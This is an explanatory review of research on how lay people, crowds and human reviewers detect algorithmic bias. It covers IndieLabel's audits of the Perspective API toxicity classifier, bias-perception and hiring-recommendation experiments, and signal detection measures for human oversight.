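The researchers compared men's and women's salaries in four clusters defined by age and experience. Only the cluster of older, more experienced workers showed a significant difference (p = 0.036). The paper reports that people often flagged this cluster's chart and presents the match as support for the method. However, it gives no flagging rates for any of the four charts, so readers can't calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate. It also doesn't give the number of participants, who were university students and colleagues from varied educational backgrounds.

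Even the single match is doubtful. If there were no real differences, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. The eight figures that the paper presents as average salaries are also identical to eight figures in its table of model errors, so at least one of the tables is wrong. Tupakula and Shamsuddin call the work an early pilot and ask for larger, better controlled tests. Their abstract still describes people's perceptions as reliably matching known cases of bias, which these results can't establish.

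The researchers suggest using the method when information about sensitive groups is missing, but whoever makes the chart still has to know each person's group to colour the dots red or blue. A viewer who sees only coloured dots can notice a gap but can't tell who is worse off or whether there is a good reason for it.

### Matching a test and finding what it missed

If lay people's answers agree with a statistical test, those answers might be able to replace the test when it is difficult to run. But agreement can't show that people find bias the test misses, because when the test is the answer key, anything only the people notice is counted as a mistake.

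Suppose an automated test flags 20 of 100 outputs and a crowd flags 25, with 18 in common. If the test is the answer key, the crowd has a hit rate of 90% and seven false alarms. Now suppose independent reviewers examine all 100 outputs and confirm bias in the 18 shared flags, five of the crowd's seven extra ones, and both of the test's extra ones. The crowd has found five biased outputs that the test missed, and the test has found two that the crowd missed. Without the independent review, the experiment could not show what each method adds.

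Beat the Machine came closer to this second design because reviewers, not the classifier, decided which pages were offensive. To apply the design to bias, researchers would need reviewers who can recognise harm, including harm to groups they don't belong to. The researchers would also have to examine some outputs that neither the reviewers nor the automated checks flagged, since both could miss the same bias.

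### How the presentation of a report affects reviewers

Many companies combine software with human review, so reviewers see only what the software shows them. Law, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, tested how much the presentation matters. All 16 participants had trained machine learning models, and six had checked their own models for bias, so they were not lay auditors.

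Participants imagined they were consultants auditing two models that rated employees as below, at or above the required standard. For each combination of gender and ethnicity, the software calculated ten measures, such as the share of people the model had rated correctly. It flagged 12 measures in each audit because they differed significantly from the figures for everyone else. Participants had up to ten minutes per model to mark any measures that deserved further investigation.

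Each participant used two versions of the report, in varying order. One displayed every measure and highlighted the 12 flagged ones in yellow. The other listed only the flagged measures, but the researchers told participants they could see the rest by clicking on a group's name.

Participants marked an average of 2.25 measures that the software had not flagged with the highlighted version, compared with 0.56 with the list. Flagged measures made up 77.5% of their selections with the highlighted version and 94.1% with the list. Neither the number of flagged measures they chose (7.31 and 8.19) nor the time they took differed significantly. The list mainly led people to pay less attention to what the software had left out.

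Participants had sensible reasons for marking measures the software had not flagged. Some marked extreme values, such as when the model gave every adequate employee in a group the lowest rating. One person considered a wrong "below" rating especially harmful and looked for it even where the software had flagged nothing. Another marked a group with low accuracy because it had few examples in the training data. Still, the study did not establish which of these measures reflected real bias, so marking more of them doesn't prove that people found more bias. Some participants also found the amount of information in the highlighted version overwhelming.

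Lay people can often spot a disparity on a dashboard without understanding the measures behind it. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a fairness dashboard to 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard used artificial data with known biases to describe a system that recommends job vacancies. Participants chose an attribute, such as age or gender, and named the group that the system treated worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers such as "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong.

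People who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed, but those who scored higher on a test of how the dashboard worked were not. The median score on that test was only 43%, even after people had used the dashboard. Verheyden and colleagues explain that the dashboard shows at a glance which groups do worst, so people can find the right answer without knowing what the measures mean. Because the dashboard already shows these groups, the experiment doesn't test whether lay people can find bias that software has missed.

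Software can also help people search without telling them which groups to compare. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied programs that sort a model's errors into clusters of similar images. They asked 15 people to look at these clusters and describe where an object-recognition model was failing, for example on photographs taken in snow. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on new images that matched each description.

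People were right more often when they saw clusters than when they saw randomly selected errors. But different people often described the same cluster differently, and a description that fitted more of its images was no more likely to be correct. A bias audit that used this method would therefore need the same final check on new data. For example, an auditor might see several misidentified women in a cluster and blame gender when the cause was the lighting.

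### No equal-budget test of lay auditors and fairness tools

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given lay auditors and an automated fairness tool the same budget to search the same system for bias. The closest recent experiments had different designs. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, compared 71 human auditors working with and without AI help. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), software finds the cases and people rank them. Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find harmful AI-generated images, allows a comparison of human labels with safety-filter labels, but not of two searches with equal budgets.

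One reason may be that developers of fairness tools have mostly automated measurement. *Bita* (2025) reviews 42 published fairness-testing tools, of which 39 compare groups or calculate fairness measures and none supports open-ended exploration by people.

A fair comparison would have to include all the costs of both methods. Lay auditors need pay, instructions and someone to check their reports. An automated tool costs little per run, but an engineer has to choose the groups, write the inputs and interpret the results. Reviewers would then have to confirm each finding without knowing which method produced it, and researchers would count 50 reports of the same stereotype as one problem.

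The choice of automated test could also affect the result of a comparison, since a crowd that outperformed one test might not outperform another. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten automated tests to the same ten leading models. The tests agreed that bias was present, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than random orderings would. The models may have been too similar to rank, a possibility the paper examines at length. The tests also disagreed about the direction of the bias. Those that forced a model to choose tended to find overcorrection against the usual stereotype, while those that let it write freely found answers in line with the stereotype.

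## IndieLabel: lay audits of a toxicity classifier

A person who sees a website block a harmless comment has evidence of one mistake. To show that the software often makes such mistakes on some topic, they would have to compare their own labels with the software's on thousands of comments. At ten seconds each, 5,000 comments would take about 14 hours. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, tried to solve this problem with IndieLabel, a web tool that asks someone to label a few comments and predicts how that person would label the rest. They argue that expert audits test only what experts think to test, and that users see effects of algorithms that experts don't.

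### Perspective API and its automated tests

Lam and colleagues tried the tool on Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic a text is. Google released the API in 2017, and its technology unit Jigsaw runs it. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that a score of 0.6 corresponds to six out of ten human raters calling a comment toxic.

Publishers such as the New York Times and Spain's El País used the scores to choose comments for human review, or to label or reject comments automatically. By 2021 Jigsaw was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Researchers used the same scores to measure language models. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5. An error in the classifier could therefore block a reader's comment on a news site or distort a study of a language model.

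Such a score can hide a minority's view, just as a majority vote can. If three raters in ten object to a comment, the correct score is 0.3, and a site with a threshold of 0.5 will publish it. The score also depends on who the raters are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a randomly chosen comment toxic.

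Perspective API had passed an automated bias test. The testers put different identity terms into toxic and harmless sentences and calculated an AUC for each term. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) reports AUCs between 0.96 and 1.0 for every English term and takes this as a sign that the classifier was unbiased.

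That conclusion doesn't follow, because an AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless sentences about one group all score 0.6 and toxic ones 0.9, while for another group the scores are 0.1 and 0.9. Both groups have an AUC of 1.0, but a site with a threshold of 0.5 would block every harmless sentence about the first group and none about the second.

Experts had found bias in the classifier by other methods. *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, cites earlier research in which the classifier gave higher toxicity scores to text that mentioned race or gender or used phrases associated with African American English. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) repeated queries from 2017 and found clear improvements on those examples, but the classifier still flagged harmless text and missed toxic text in common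 situations.

### How IndieLabel works

The auditor first rates about 20 social media posts on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The posts cover the whole range of toxicity, with extra ones near the border between toxic and non-toxic. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) says that the team showed 20 ratings to be enough, but the code that Lam, Gordon and colleagues published as *IndieLabel* requires at least 40 ratings to train a model.

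The tool then predicts the auditor's ratings of thousands of other posts by collaborative filtering. Film sites use this technique to find people who liked the same films as a customer and recommend other films those people enjoyed. IndieLabel applies it to the ratings that the classifier's developers had collected for training. It needs each rater's separate answers, because an average would not show which raters agreed with each other.

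Suppose four people have rated four comments from 0 (not at all toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and the auditor has rated only the first three. We can measure how similar each rater is to the auditor by adding up the differences between their ratings of those three comments. Each rater then gets a weight of 1 / (1 + total difference), so raters more similar to the auditor count for more.

| Person | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Comment 4 | Total difference | Weight |
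|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 0 | 3 | 1 | ? | | |
| Rater A | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rater B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rater C | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Rater D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

The predicted rating for comment 4 is the weighted average, (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 1) / 1.3, or about 2.5. The plain average of the four ratings is 1.75. If a rating of 2 or more counts as toxic, a classifier that had learned the plain average would not flag the comment, and the tool would list it as one the auditor would probably have flagged. IndieLabel trains a model on far more ratings, which takes 30 to 60 seconds, but relies on the same kind of similarity.

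Next, the auditor chooses a topic from a menu or creates one from a list of words. A chart shows how often the classifier and the predicted ratings agree on posts about that topic, and in which direction they differ. The auditor reads some of the posts, forms a hypothesis about what is going wrong, and checks it on other posts or topics. For the report, the auditor selects examples and writes notes explaining why each is or isn't toxic. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

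IndieLabel uses the auditor's own opinion as the standard and looks for places where the classifier differs from it. It can therefore find problems that would count as the auditor's errors under a fixed answer key, such as the t-test in the chart experiment. But it can't show whether the auditor's opinion is reasonable.

### What 17 people found

Lam and colleagues recruited 17 people without technical training. In one task, everyone followed a fixed audit, using either a model built from their own ratings or one built from groups they had selected. In another, they explored topics of their choice with their personal model. All the setups used predicted ratings, so they don't show how much the participants would have found by reading posts for half an hour.

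Participants working separately found some of the same problems as earlier expert audits. This supports the method, because the participants had no training in auditing and each used only a few ratings. It also gives some reason to take their other findings seriously, although someone who is right about a well-known problem may still be wrong about an obscure one.

The findings that Lam and colleagues call "previously underreported" include both hate that the classifier missed and harmless speech that it flagged. The classifier gave low scores to veiled hate, which spreads a stigma without obvious insults. An example might be a comment that a neighbourhood "was safe until those families came". The classifier also gave high scores to slurs that members of marginalised communities have reclaimed and use among themselves. Stanford HAI adds that it flagged too many posts about sensitive subjects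 such as race and sexual assault.

The identity-swap test would probably have missed the first two problems. Its designers had to decide in advance which sentences were toxic, so its toxic examples were unlikely to include hate too veiled for them to notice. Reclaimed slurs are difficult because the same words can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. Even an auditor may not know who wrote a post if they see only the text, so some of the posts that participants considered harmless may have been real insults.

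### When predictions are wrong

An auditor who relies on predicted ratings may report a disagreement that doesn't exist. Suppose a topic has 1,000 posts, the auditor would disagree with the classifier about 50 of them, and the tool predicts the auditor's opinion correctly 90% of the time. The tool will show 45 of the 50 real disagreements. It will also show 95 false ones, because it gets a tenth of the other 950 posts wrong. Only about a third of the 140 disagreements it shows would be real.

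The auditor can catch many of these errors by reading the posts, and can leave out of the report any post that the tool predicted they would find offensive but that they find harmless. Stanford HAI also notes that auditors can rate more posts to improve their model. But nobody reads all 140, so a claim about how often the classifier fails still depends on the predictions. To check such a claim, the auditor could rate a random sample of posts from the topic without seeing the predictions or the classifier's scores, then count their disagreements with the classifier.

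Auditors can't find the five real disagreements that the tool left out by reading the listed posts. Such omissions are probably most common for people whose views few raters share. Without raters A and B in the example above, the prediction for comment 4 would have come only from C and D and fallen from 2.5 to 0.7. The tool would then have shown the auditor and the classifier in agreement, and the audit would have missed the insult. The method is meant to find harms that the majority overlooks, but it works only if the original raters included enough people from the minority.

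Outside evidence suggests that personalized predictions are at least better than a single standard for everyone. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning classifiers such as Perspective API to individuals improved their accuracy by 86% on average. This is a relative improvement, and it doesn't show how many errors remained or whether they mostly affected people with unusual views.

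### Personal disagreement and group bias

Some people tolerate swearing and others don't, so some people will disagree with a classifier whatever it flags. Participants disagreed about a slur for people with an intellectual disability. Some thought a post needed moderating only if it used the word to insult someone, while others thought the word was always ableist and had no place in their community. A classifier that flags every use would be too strict for the first group, and one that flags only insults would be too lenient for the second.

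An auditor needs a comparison to turn a disagreement into evidence of bias. Suppose the classifier flags 30 of 100 posts about Islam that an auditor considers harmless. If it also flags 28 of 100 such posts about Christianity, the auditor is probably just more tolerant than the classifier. If it flags only 8 of the posts about Christianity, the auditor has much better evidence that the classifier treats the two religions differently. Other auditors, including Muslims and Christians, would then have to find a similar gap in their own audits. IndieLabel lets people compare topics this way, but they can also audit one topic without making a comparison.

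Lam replies in the Stanford HAI article that developers need to know about such differences before they choose how the system should behave. On this view, conflicting reports are useful even though they don't settle how it should behave. A developer could learn from the reports about the disability slur that its rule favours one group of users over another. It could then explain that choice or let each community set its own rule.

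Later research gives some evidence that lay judgements are more than arbitrary preferences. *Beyond Bias Detection* asked 110 people to evaluate 13 government systems that used algorithms to inform decisions. Participants applied their ideas of fairness consistently and adjusted them to the details of each case. But people can be consistent and still disagree with each other, so a developer would still have to decide whose standard to follow.

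### How new the findings were

Stanford HAI describes some of the findings as problems that "hadn't been flagged before". Lam and colleagues more cautiously call them "previously underreported", which fits the evidence better. Earlier research had shown that mentioning race could raise a comment's score, which overlaps with the complaint that the classifier flagged too many posts about race. Researchers also knew that language models tend to miss hate speech that avoids slurs. The lay auditors may have been the first to document particular examples of these problems in Perspective API, but others had already described the general weaknesses.

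Published audits are also an incomplete record of what experts can find. Jigsaw's engineers may have known about reclaimed slurs without publishing anything, and academic auditors may have had space to publish only their clearest results. A direct test would have given experts the same posts, tool and half hour. If they had still missed the reclaimed slurs, the case that lay auditors have special knowledge would be much stronger. The present evidence supports the smaller but still useful claim that people without technical training can, in an afternoon, find problems that published audits don't list.

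### Later use and the closure of Perspective API

Lam hopes that companies will let users audit systems before release, when developers can still easily change them. An independent organisation could also host audits without a company's cooperation, but it would have to obtain a suitable dataset and rely on public pressure to get problems fixed. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance later put a public version of IndieLabel on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and apps. Users could send their reports to the alliance's AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which calls this the only public version of the tool to date. Its Hugging Face page lists the app as "sleeping", meaning it has paused after a period without use.

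Lam also says that developers could easily adapt the method to social media feeds or to software that rates job applicants. The method suits feeds better, because a user's opinion of a post is a reasonable standard for what that user should see. A layperson's opinion of a job applicant is a much weaker standard, since it may be uninformed or prejudiced. The employer would also need many people to rate the same applicants separately before the tool could predict anyone's opinion.

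Other researchers have taken up the broader idea that users can lead audits. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system that collects a community's ordinary conversations with language models, along with what each person wanted and whether they thought the answer succeeded. The system doesn't need to predict people's opinions, but it covers only the conversations they share. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), based on a project with teachers in Hawaiʻi, argues that designers have paid too little attention to tools for particular communities and the harms those communities experience. WeAudit, a platform built after IndieLabel, is designed to make users' reports more useful to the companies that receive them.

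Jigsaw will keep Perspective API active until 31 December 2026 and will not help customers move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure for research on language models and online speech. After the service closes, outside researchers will no longer be able to send new comments to the classifier to check whether the errors that the 17 participants reported still occur.

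## Experiments on who notices bias and who does not

The people who tried IndieLabel chose their own topics and used their own opinions as the standard. In other experiments, researchers showed people biased material and recorded whether they noticed it, objected to it or acted on it. The results depend partly on who the people are, but at least as much on how they see the material.

### Where people look

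DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, gave 23 users very little guidance, to see where they would look on their own. In an hour-long video interview, each participant searched Google Images for potentially harmful results while thinking aloud. For the next 14 days, they kept a diary of such cases from any system, whether they searched for them or came across them by chance. Finally, groups of participants discussed some of the diary cases.

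The diaries produced 160 reports with supporting evidence, covering gender, race, sexual orientation, class, age, body type, disability, religion and politics. The researchers paid $5 a report for up to six reports per person, so participants submitted at least 22 of the 160 without pay.

People's own experiences and the biases they had met in society strongly guided what they searched for and how they interpreted the results. For example, someone whose classmates mocked their weight might search for "healthy person" and look at the body shapes, while a thin engineer might never think to do so. The biases a crowd finds therefore depend on who joins it. DeVos and colleagues invited every man who filled in their recruitment form but still ended up with half as many men as women, and no volunteer described themselves as very conservative. The researchers suspect that the subject matters more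 to people from marginalised groups, which would leave a volunteer crowd with gaps of its own.

The researchers also found group discussion invaluable for working out what a result meant. Unlike a majority vote, a discussion lets the one person who recognises an insult explain it to the others. The 160 reports can't be used to calculate the participants' hit rate or false alarm rate, because DeVos and colleagues deliberately defined harm broadly and nobody had a list of all the biased outputs the participants could have found.

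### Who rates biased results as harmful

Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, showed everyone material from the same small set of cases, so differences in the answers came from the people and not from where they had looked. Each participant saw four pages of image search results in random order:

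- "professor style", which returned only men, or "doctor", which returned only white men
- "weddings" or "romantic couples", which returned only heterosexual couples
- "babies", which returned only white babies, or "CEO", which returned only white men
- "flower" or "tree", as a neutral case

Earlier research had documented the six biased cases. The researchers classed the three biased pairs as mainly about gender, sexual orientation and race. Participants rated each page on a seven-point scale from "totally unharmful bias" to "totally harmful bias" and explained their ratings. They also answered questions about their identity, experience of discrimination, friends and family, and knowledge of algorithms. The analysis covers 2,179 people in the United States. The table shows the share who rated a page as somewhat, very or totally harmful.

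| Participants | Gender cases | Sexual orientation cases | Race cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalised gender | 69.1% | 41.6% | 74.5% |
| Other participants | 45.2% | 23.5% | 56.0% |
| Marginalised sexual orientation | 67.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% |
| Other participants | 56.5% | 27.7% | 61.6% |
| Marginalised race | 54.9% | 27.6% | 62.9% |
| Other participants | 61.6% | 35.2% | 66.2% |

The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the effects of each factor. People of marginalised genders had about 1.6 to 1.9 times the odds of giving a more severe rating, depending on the case. For people of marginalised sexual orientations, the figure ranged from 1.25 for the gender cases to 1.84 for the cases about couples. Both groups also gave higher ratings to cases that were mainly about other groups. Women, for example, tended to rate racial bias as more severe.

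The pattern did not hold for race. People of marginalised races were no more likely than white participants to give severe ratings to the gender cases or even to the race cases, and their odds of giving the couples a severe rating were about 20% lower. Kingsley and colleagues had expected the opposite from earlier psychological research, and they say they don't know the reason. They suggest that public attention to racism may have made people of all races alert to it. The analysis also put all marginalised races into one category, which would hide any differences between groups such as Black and Asian participants. The "CEO" page left out women as well as people of colour, so its ratings don't measure reactions to racial bias alone.

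People who faced discrimination more often in daily life also gave more severe ratings in all three sets. So did people with friends or relatives of marginalised genders or sexual orientations, whose odds of giving a more severe rating were roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times as high. Having friends or relatives of marginalised races made no significant difference. Neither did familiarity with algorithms, which is encouraging for recruiting lay auditors. Kingsley and colleagues propose recruiting "allies" with relevant experience or relationships, so that the people a system harms don't have to do all the work of examining it.

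They also consider awareness of social bias a good quality in an ally, but their own results cast doubt on choosing people for it. On the race cases, participants who called themselves "not very aware" of social bias gave, if anything, more severe ratings than those who called themselves "very aware".

A severe rating doesn't show that a participant noticed bias unprompted, because the scale labeled every page a "bias" from the start. The statistical models also leave out the flowers and trees, so someone who rated everything as harmful would look like an excellent auditor despite a false alarm rate of 100%.

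The written explanations show how people can notice a gap in the results and still accept it. The researchers read 108 explanations from people who had rated a page as unharmful. In 47, participants judged the search engine on technical grounds, such as whether the pictures matched the search term. In another 31, they thought the results were diverse enough, and in 10 they thought the results simply reflected society. One participant excused the wedding pictures because the couples were of different races, "although there are more straight couples". The racial variety seems to have distracted this participant from the bias the page was chosen to show.

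### Noticing a pattern in training data

Bias is visible in image search results, but its cause often lies in the training data, where an attentive person could in principle spot it before the system makes any decisions. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) tested whether lay people notice it there. They built 12 versions of a prototype that recognises emotions from faces and ran three online experiments with 769 people in total.

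Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments. In the first, most of the happy faces in the training pictures were white and most of the sad faces were Black. A model trained on such pictures can learn to treat skin colour as a sign of sadness. In the second, one race was missing, so participants might see only white faces in both the happy and sad categories. The third had equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared five sets of pictures: happy white and sad Black faces, happy Black and sad white faces, only white faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated. The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

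Most participants in all three experiments reported no bias. In the third, Black participants were more likely than white participants to see a problem, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. These participants were less troubled by other imbalances, including some that would also have made the system unreliable. This fits the finding by DeVos and colleagues that people best recognise problems they have already encountered. Even a well-chosen crowd may therefore notice a demeaning pattern but miss an imbalance that demeans no one.

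People's answers changed once they saw the system read white faces correctly and misread Black ones. They then judged the system by its errors and paid little attention to the training pictures. Chen calls bias in performance "very, very persuasive". A company that shows people its training data and hears no complaints has therefore learned little about whether they would object to the finished product.

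Sundar was surprised that people missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face". But participants were asked how the system treated people, not what they noticed in the pictures. A participant could see that all the sad faces were Black and still call the system fair, because they didn't know that a model can learn from such a coincidence. The experiments don't distinguish between failing to see the pattern and failing to understand its effect on the model, and these problems need different remedies.

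### Following biased recommendations

Many reviewers decide whether to follow an AI system's recommendations without looking for bias as such, yet their employers count on them to stop unfair ones. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this arrangement with 528 people who chose candidates for 16 occupations. Half the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and systems analyst, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

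In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. A separate group of people had confirmed that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers discard rounds in which a participant wasn't paying attention. A careful participant therefore always chose either two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or one white candidate and two non-white candidates.

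The first round had no AI recommendations. In the other three, simulated recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers took the rates for moderate bias from tests of three real language models. They also reversed these rates to see whether people would follow a bias in the other direction. The table gives the estimated probability that participants chose mostly white candidates, based on 1,526 valid rounds.

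| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias, about 75% in favour of white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias, about 75% in favour of the others | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's recommendations were neutral or moderately biased, people's choices matched its rates closely enough that the differences could be due to chance. People resisted only the most extreme recommendations, and only slightly. Considering the recommendations poor gave participants limited protection. Among those who did, severe bias against white candidates for well-paid jobs still cut the probability of choosing mostly white candidates by about 45 percentage points.

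This experiment recorded what people chose but did not measure whether they noticed the bias. The researchers told participants that the study was about efficiency and whether AI and people make similar choices. Each participant also saw severe bias only once. A fair system picking two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both white candidates one time in six, so a single round gave little reason for suspicion. Because the four were equally good, following the AI did not lower the quality of participants' selections. People might resist more if the AI recommended someone plainly worse.

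In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They told the participants who used a biased AI system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models used neither characteristic. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with no AI (460 people), a fair AI (474) or a generic AI (477). Their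 pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Those with an AI saw its grade for every characteristic, so a user of the generic system could see a man receive two plus signs for his gender and a woman two minus signs.

The professionals followed the recommendations far less closely than the participants in the American study. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men, but this preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair AI did not remove the professionals' nationality bias, which included a tendency to favour compatriots.

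Even a small push, such as a 55% rate, can change the totals if it always goes in the same direction. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, by about the same amount whether or not they had an AI. The final choices therefore reflected both their preferences and the AI's bias, which human review did not remove.

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer instructions on when to overrule an AI. Some reviewers may therefore recognise an unfair recommendation and still let it pass. Since everyone with the generic AI received the warning, the experiment can't show whether the outcome would have been worse without it.

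### Ability and willingness to flag

A reviewer who flags few outputs may be unable to recognise unfairness, or may recognise it but want more evidence before reporting it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to tell these explanations apart. Sensitivity is how well someone can distinguish unfair outputs from fair ones. Response bias, which has nothing to do with prejudice, is how readily they report unfairness for a given amount of evidence. Someone must also choose a standard of fairness to determine which flags are correct.

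Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs, or 5%, are unfair. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 20% flags 30 of the 50 unfair outputs and 190 of the 950 fair ones. Only 30 of the 220 flags, or about 14%, are right.

Telling this reviewer to be more careful would change how willing they are to flag outputs, but not how well they can tell unfair outputs from fair ones. The theory's standard model illustrates this with two overlapping bell curves, one for the evidence from fair outputs and one for the evidence from unfair outputs.

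| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Unfair outputs found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 20% | 30 of 50 | 190 | 14% |
| Same ability, more cautious | 29% | 5% | about 15 of 50 | 48 | 23% |
| Better ability | 60% | 5% | 30 of 50 | 48 | 39% |

The cautious reviewer makes far fewer false accusations but misses 35 of the 50 unfair outputs. A second reviewer can also help. If two people with the original rates work independently and a team acts only on outputs both flag, they catch 18 of the 50 and raise 38 false alarms, so 32% of their joint flags are right. That calculation doesn't hold if they tend to miss the same biases, as when crowd workers accept a familiar stereotype because it seems normal to them.

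Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, measured sensitivity and response bias directly, but for decisions by a fictional panel of managers rather than an AI. Participants first practised a simple rule, that employees with an average score above 3.5 deserved a pay rise, until they got 18 out of 20 cases right. They then saw 256 decisions one at a time, each with the employee's scores, name and portrait, and flagged those that might be biased. All participants were white, and the study varied only the employees' gender.

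The estimates from the first experiment, which had 247 participants, imply that a reviewer would flag about 75% of unfair decisions (the hit rate) and about 16% of fair ones (the false alarm rate). Because a quarter of the decisions were unfair, about 60% of that reviewer's flags would be correct. If only 5% of the decisions had been unfair, about 20% would be. Most people who review AI outputs have a less clear rule to apply than these participants did, and less practice applying it.

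Participants were much more willing to flag bias when the panel refused a rise than when it granted one, whether or not the decision was fair. In the first experiment, the difference corresponds to false alarm rates of about 24% for refusals and 11% for rises. Reviewers like these would tend to overlook favouritism, even though it can be as unfair as an undeserved refusal for another group.

Stereotypes had a smaller effect of the same kind. Participants were quicker to flag a refused pay rise when the employee was a woman and a granted one when the employee was a man. A later experiment with 487 people found no sign that participants were better at telling fair decisions from unfair ones in familiar cases. They needed less evidence to flag a decision that matched the usual story about women's pay, so they would also wrongly flag more fair decisions of that kind.

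### Why single outputs hide a difference in rates

The participants in that study could judge each decision on its own because they knew the rule and had the scores. Reviewers of many AI systems have no such rule, and the bias exists only as a difference between groups. For example, the screening software selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 equally qualified applicants from group B. If it treated B like A, it would reject 40 people from group B instead of 55. But no single rejection shows whether it is one of the 15 extra ones. A reviewer could therefore read every file carefully, find each rejection defensible, and approve a biased system.

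Jakob and colleagues give an everyday example of the same problem. Someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how that civil servant treats everyone else. Even a few comparisons aren't enough to judge the screening software. If a reviewer looked at ten random applicants from each group, group B would appear to do as well as group A or better about one time in three.

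People who see many cases can form a rough impression of the rates, but stereotypes affect that impression too. After the 256 decisions, Jakob and colleagues asked participants to rate the panel from 0 to 4, where 2 meant no overall gender bias and higher numbers meant bias against women. The average rating was 3.01 when the panel was biased against women. When it was equally biased against men, the average was 1.62, less than half as far from the midpoint. When it made the same number of mistakes in each direction for both genders, the average was 2.24, slightly toward bias against women.

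The researchers also tested a version in which the bias fit no familiar story. The panel assigned trainees to one of two equally good departments, and its mistakes followed gender as strictly as before. Participants were much worse at noticing this pattern, although slightly better at spotting the individual mistakes. If people judge AI outputs in the same way, reviewers who check outputs one by one will tend to report the biases they expect and miss unfamiliar ones, however often these recur.

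### What helps reviewers

Showing people how a system performs for each group has the clearest support as a way to help them notice bias. Participants in the Penn State experiments recognised bias when they saw unequal errors between groups, after most had missed it in the training data. In a test by Verheyden and colleagues, most users of a fairness dashboard could name the worst-treated group from the figures for each group. In both cases, someone had already chosen which groups to display.

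Showing candidates side by side did not stop biased recommendations from changing people's choices in either hiring experiment. The candidates differed in more than their group, so a reviewer could always find another reason for the AI's preference. A pair of identical applications with different names would remove those other reasons. A running total would expose a pattern across rounds. After ten rounds of the most severely biased recommendations in the study by Wilson and colleagues, it would show 20 white candidates recommended and none from the other group. Neither hiring experiment tested these displays, so it is a reasonable guess that they would help reviewers make such decisions.

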